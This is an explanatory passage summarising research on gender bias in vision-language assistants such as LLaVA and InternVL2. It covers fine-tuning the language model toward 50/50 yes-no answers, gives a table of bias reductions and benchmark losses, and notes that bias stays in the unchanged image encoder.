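If an assistant's expression of bias is separate from the bias in its encoder, developers should be able to reduce it without changing the encoder. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tests this on five assistants, including three versions of LLaVA. The researchers asked questions whose answers a photograph cannot show, such as whether the person is arrogant or can work under pressure. They then trained only the language model, pushing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 50% each. One version of this training updated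 all the weights in the language model's main layers, and another used LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The tests used attributes and question wordings that had not appeared in training.

| Average over five assistants | Original | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits with a significant gender difference | 86% | 38% | 56% |
| Skills with a significant gender difference | 48% | 18% | 22% |
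| Occupations with a significant gender difference | 56% | 29% | 38% |
| Score on MMBench, a general test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning reduced bias considerably, with some loss of general ability. InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models, lost nearly all its significant differences for skills and occupations. But fine-tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was the least biased at the start.

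The training objective trains the assistants to give noncommittal answers about everyone, which narrows gender differences whether or not the underlying associations weaken. The encoder stays the same, so a search engine that reuses its vectors would be no less biased.

Such a system could even be biased in the opposite direction from the assistant. In a preliminary test, the study that traced gender through Qwen2-VL used visual vectors alone to find the pictures most similar to those of florists whose gender was ambiguous. About 70% to 80% of the matches showed women, though the assistants had mostly called the florists men. However, most pictures of women in the small test collection showed indoor service scenes, so the search may have matched the setting more than the gender.
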